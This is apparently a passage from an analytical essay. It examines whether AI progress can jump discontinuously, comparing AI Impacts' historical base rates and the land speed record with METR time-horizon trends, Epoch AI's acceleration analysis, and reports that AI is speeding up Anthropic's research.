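Another commenter thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless for judging AI risk. They argued that, with enough hindsight, a researcher can find some measure on which nearly anything looks continuous, including the Industrial Revolution or the spread of the coronavirus. In their view, it matters more whether events move faster than people can respond. For example, the Aztecs experienced the arrival of large ships as an abrupt change, even though European shipbuilders may have seen smooth progress.

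Sempere replied that he had not treated any abrupt progress as gradual. He counted radar as a discontinuity, even though it improved steadily over several versions in the Second World War, because the versions came so fast and German submarines became much less effective. He added that if he had missed other discontinuities, 12 in 50 would be a lower bound.

His reply is a better defense of his own list than of AI Impacts' measure. The land speed record rose by 124 mph in under four weeks in October 1964, but no single step counts as a discontinuity when measured against the trend line that starts in 1898.

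### How AI Impacts applied the base rate to AI

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area, is more likely than other technologies to arrive in a jump. The group starts from what it calls an extremely low base rate for such jumps and finds no argument strong enough to justify a higher estimate for AGI, though it considers the question open.

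When it wrote this, AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years. One was "rocket cars", presumably a reference to the land speed record, although its later study credits jets. Land speed is absent from a later list of 88. By 2020 the group had traced the discontinuities it had found to 63 separate events, and Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

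One argument for abrupt progress is that AI could improve steadily but suddenly become far more valuable when it crosses some threshold. Transatlantic travel shows how this can happen. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew about as fast as the ocean liners of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. By 1919, aircraft could cross the Atlantic and were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the transatlantic speed record jumped.

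AI Impacts argues that developers spend more when they expect a large payoff, so higher costs offset much of the sudden gain. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar.

Another argument is that intelligence might depend on a single simple insight, so whoever found it would leap ahead. The group replies that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities have been rare.

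The land speed case bears most directly on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. AI Impacts says this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only slightly faster than the last, though it could look much like one from the outside. If developers released a better model every month and progress was a hundred times as fast as the past trend, each release would bring 100 months of past progress, or a little over eight years, so none would reach the ten-year threshold. A low rate of discontinuities is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts had a separate reason to doubt that one would happen, which is that feedback loops are common but very few grow fast enough for long enough to dominate everything else.

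Changes in the rate of progress are a better guide. Grace found sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a discontinuity. So sharp changes appeared in at least 14 of the 20 trends with a discontinuity and at most one of the 18 without. Land speed may well be that one, though Grace does not name it. She describes the link as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, anyone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress to follow.

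### Why ten years is too long a threshold for AI

AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no substantial discontinuity in either. The first was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which rose so smoothly that a point in 2008 stood out to Grace for being four years ahead of trend. The second was the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in labelling pictures. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend, but that trend covered just two earlier years of the contest, so the result is weak evidence either way.

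Two smooth trends are a small sample, and ten years of progress is a very high threshold in a field that moves as fast as AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, ten years of progress is about 33 doublings, or a ten-billion-fold increase, and one year is about a tenfold increase. By comparison, ten years of land speed progress on the single line from 1898 is about 70 mph, less than a tenth of the current record.

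The best public models can now manage tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. If the next model could do work that takes a person a 40-year career, or about 80,000 hours, it would be about three and a half years ahead of the trend. Under AI Impacts' method, that jump would not count as even a moderate discontinuity.

One commenter who debated Sempere's estimate made a similar calculation with money. A secret American project to build advanced AI might cost a trillion dollars, ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the time, which cost about $100 million. AI developers were then increasing their use of computing power fast enough to match that ten-thousandfold increase in slightly less than four years. The commenter argued that a discontinuity in AI spending was unlikely, but by the same figures, spending could jump ten-thousandfold without counting as one.

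The size of the threshold depends heavily on where the trend starts, as it does for land speed. In January, METR (2026) published doubling times for three starting years:

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 400,000-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 250-million-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 2.6-trillion-fold |
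| November 2026 figure | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 10-billion-fold |

A threshold of one year would suit AI better. It would flag a model that jumped from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take nearly seven working weeks, which employers and governments would notice. But the project's base rates can't simply be rescaled to one year, because AI Impacts did not count jumps that small.

### Has AI jumped, or has its rate changed?

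The longest AI time horizon may have jumped early in 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March that forecast already looked too low, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had managed tasks of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, managed about twelve.

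AI Impacts' formula works for this case if progress is counted in doublings. Opus 4.6 raised the time horizon measured by METR from five hours to twelve, or 1.26 doublings. That would take 248 days on the trend since 2019, but it took 76, so the model was just under six months early. On the trend since 2024, it was about five weeks early. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On the trend since 2019, that range runs from two months late to 1.8 years early, which is still far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

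The choice of scale matters even more than the choice of starting year. A straight line through the hours themselves from 2019 would make the same step about nine years early. AI Impacts would choose the exponential trend because the curve bends upwards, and that choice seems right. But Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. Speed does have such units, since going from 40 to 41 mph is the same increase as going from 700 to 701 mph. Land speed is therefore a much cleaner test of the method than AI can be.

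The evidence for a change of rate is stronger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. On three measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. This matches Grace's observation that jumps and rate changes tend to occur together.

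Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate because several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well. The three measures also lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models to improve. A fourth measure, based on coding tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate.

The fast progress in land speed records in 1964–65 lasted thirteen months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, estimated that AI's growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. It predicted that this faster pace would also slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizeable share of developers' computing power. A paper from February 2026 fitted METR's data with an S-curve, which eventually levels off.

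METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown has yet to appear. A later plateau remains possible, because an S-curve looks like an exponential until it bends. The doubling time seems robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although it changed the horizons themselves much more.

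A second change of rate may have happened at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that its models have probably been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main measurement of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but only 1.4 times when METR included all developers' models. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

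In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help with research explains why models began improving faster. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If the whole field had sped up both times, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as they originally were, and they are not. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. The land speed record is hard to interpret for the same reason. It tracks only the fastest car at any time, so a change of leader can look like a change in the technology.

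The cause matters because Sempere noted that his probabilities might hold only while humans do the research. If METR is right, that is already changing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster to double the overall pace, because research also depends on computing power. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

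Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back, but that such a shortage could still slow progress later.
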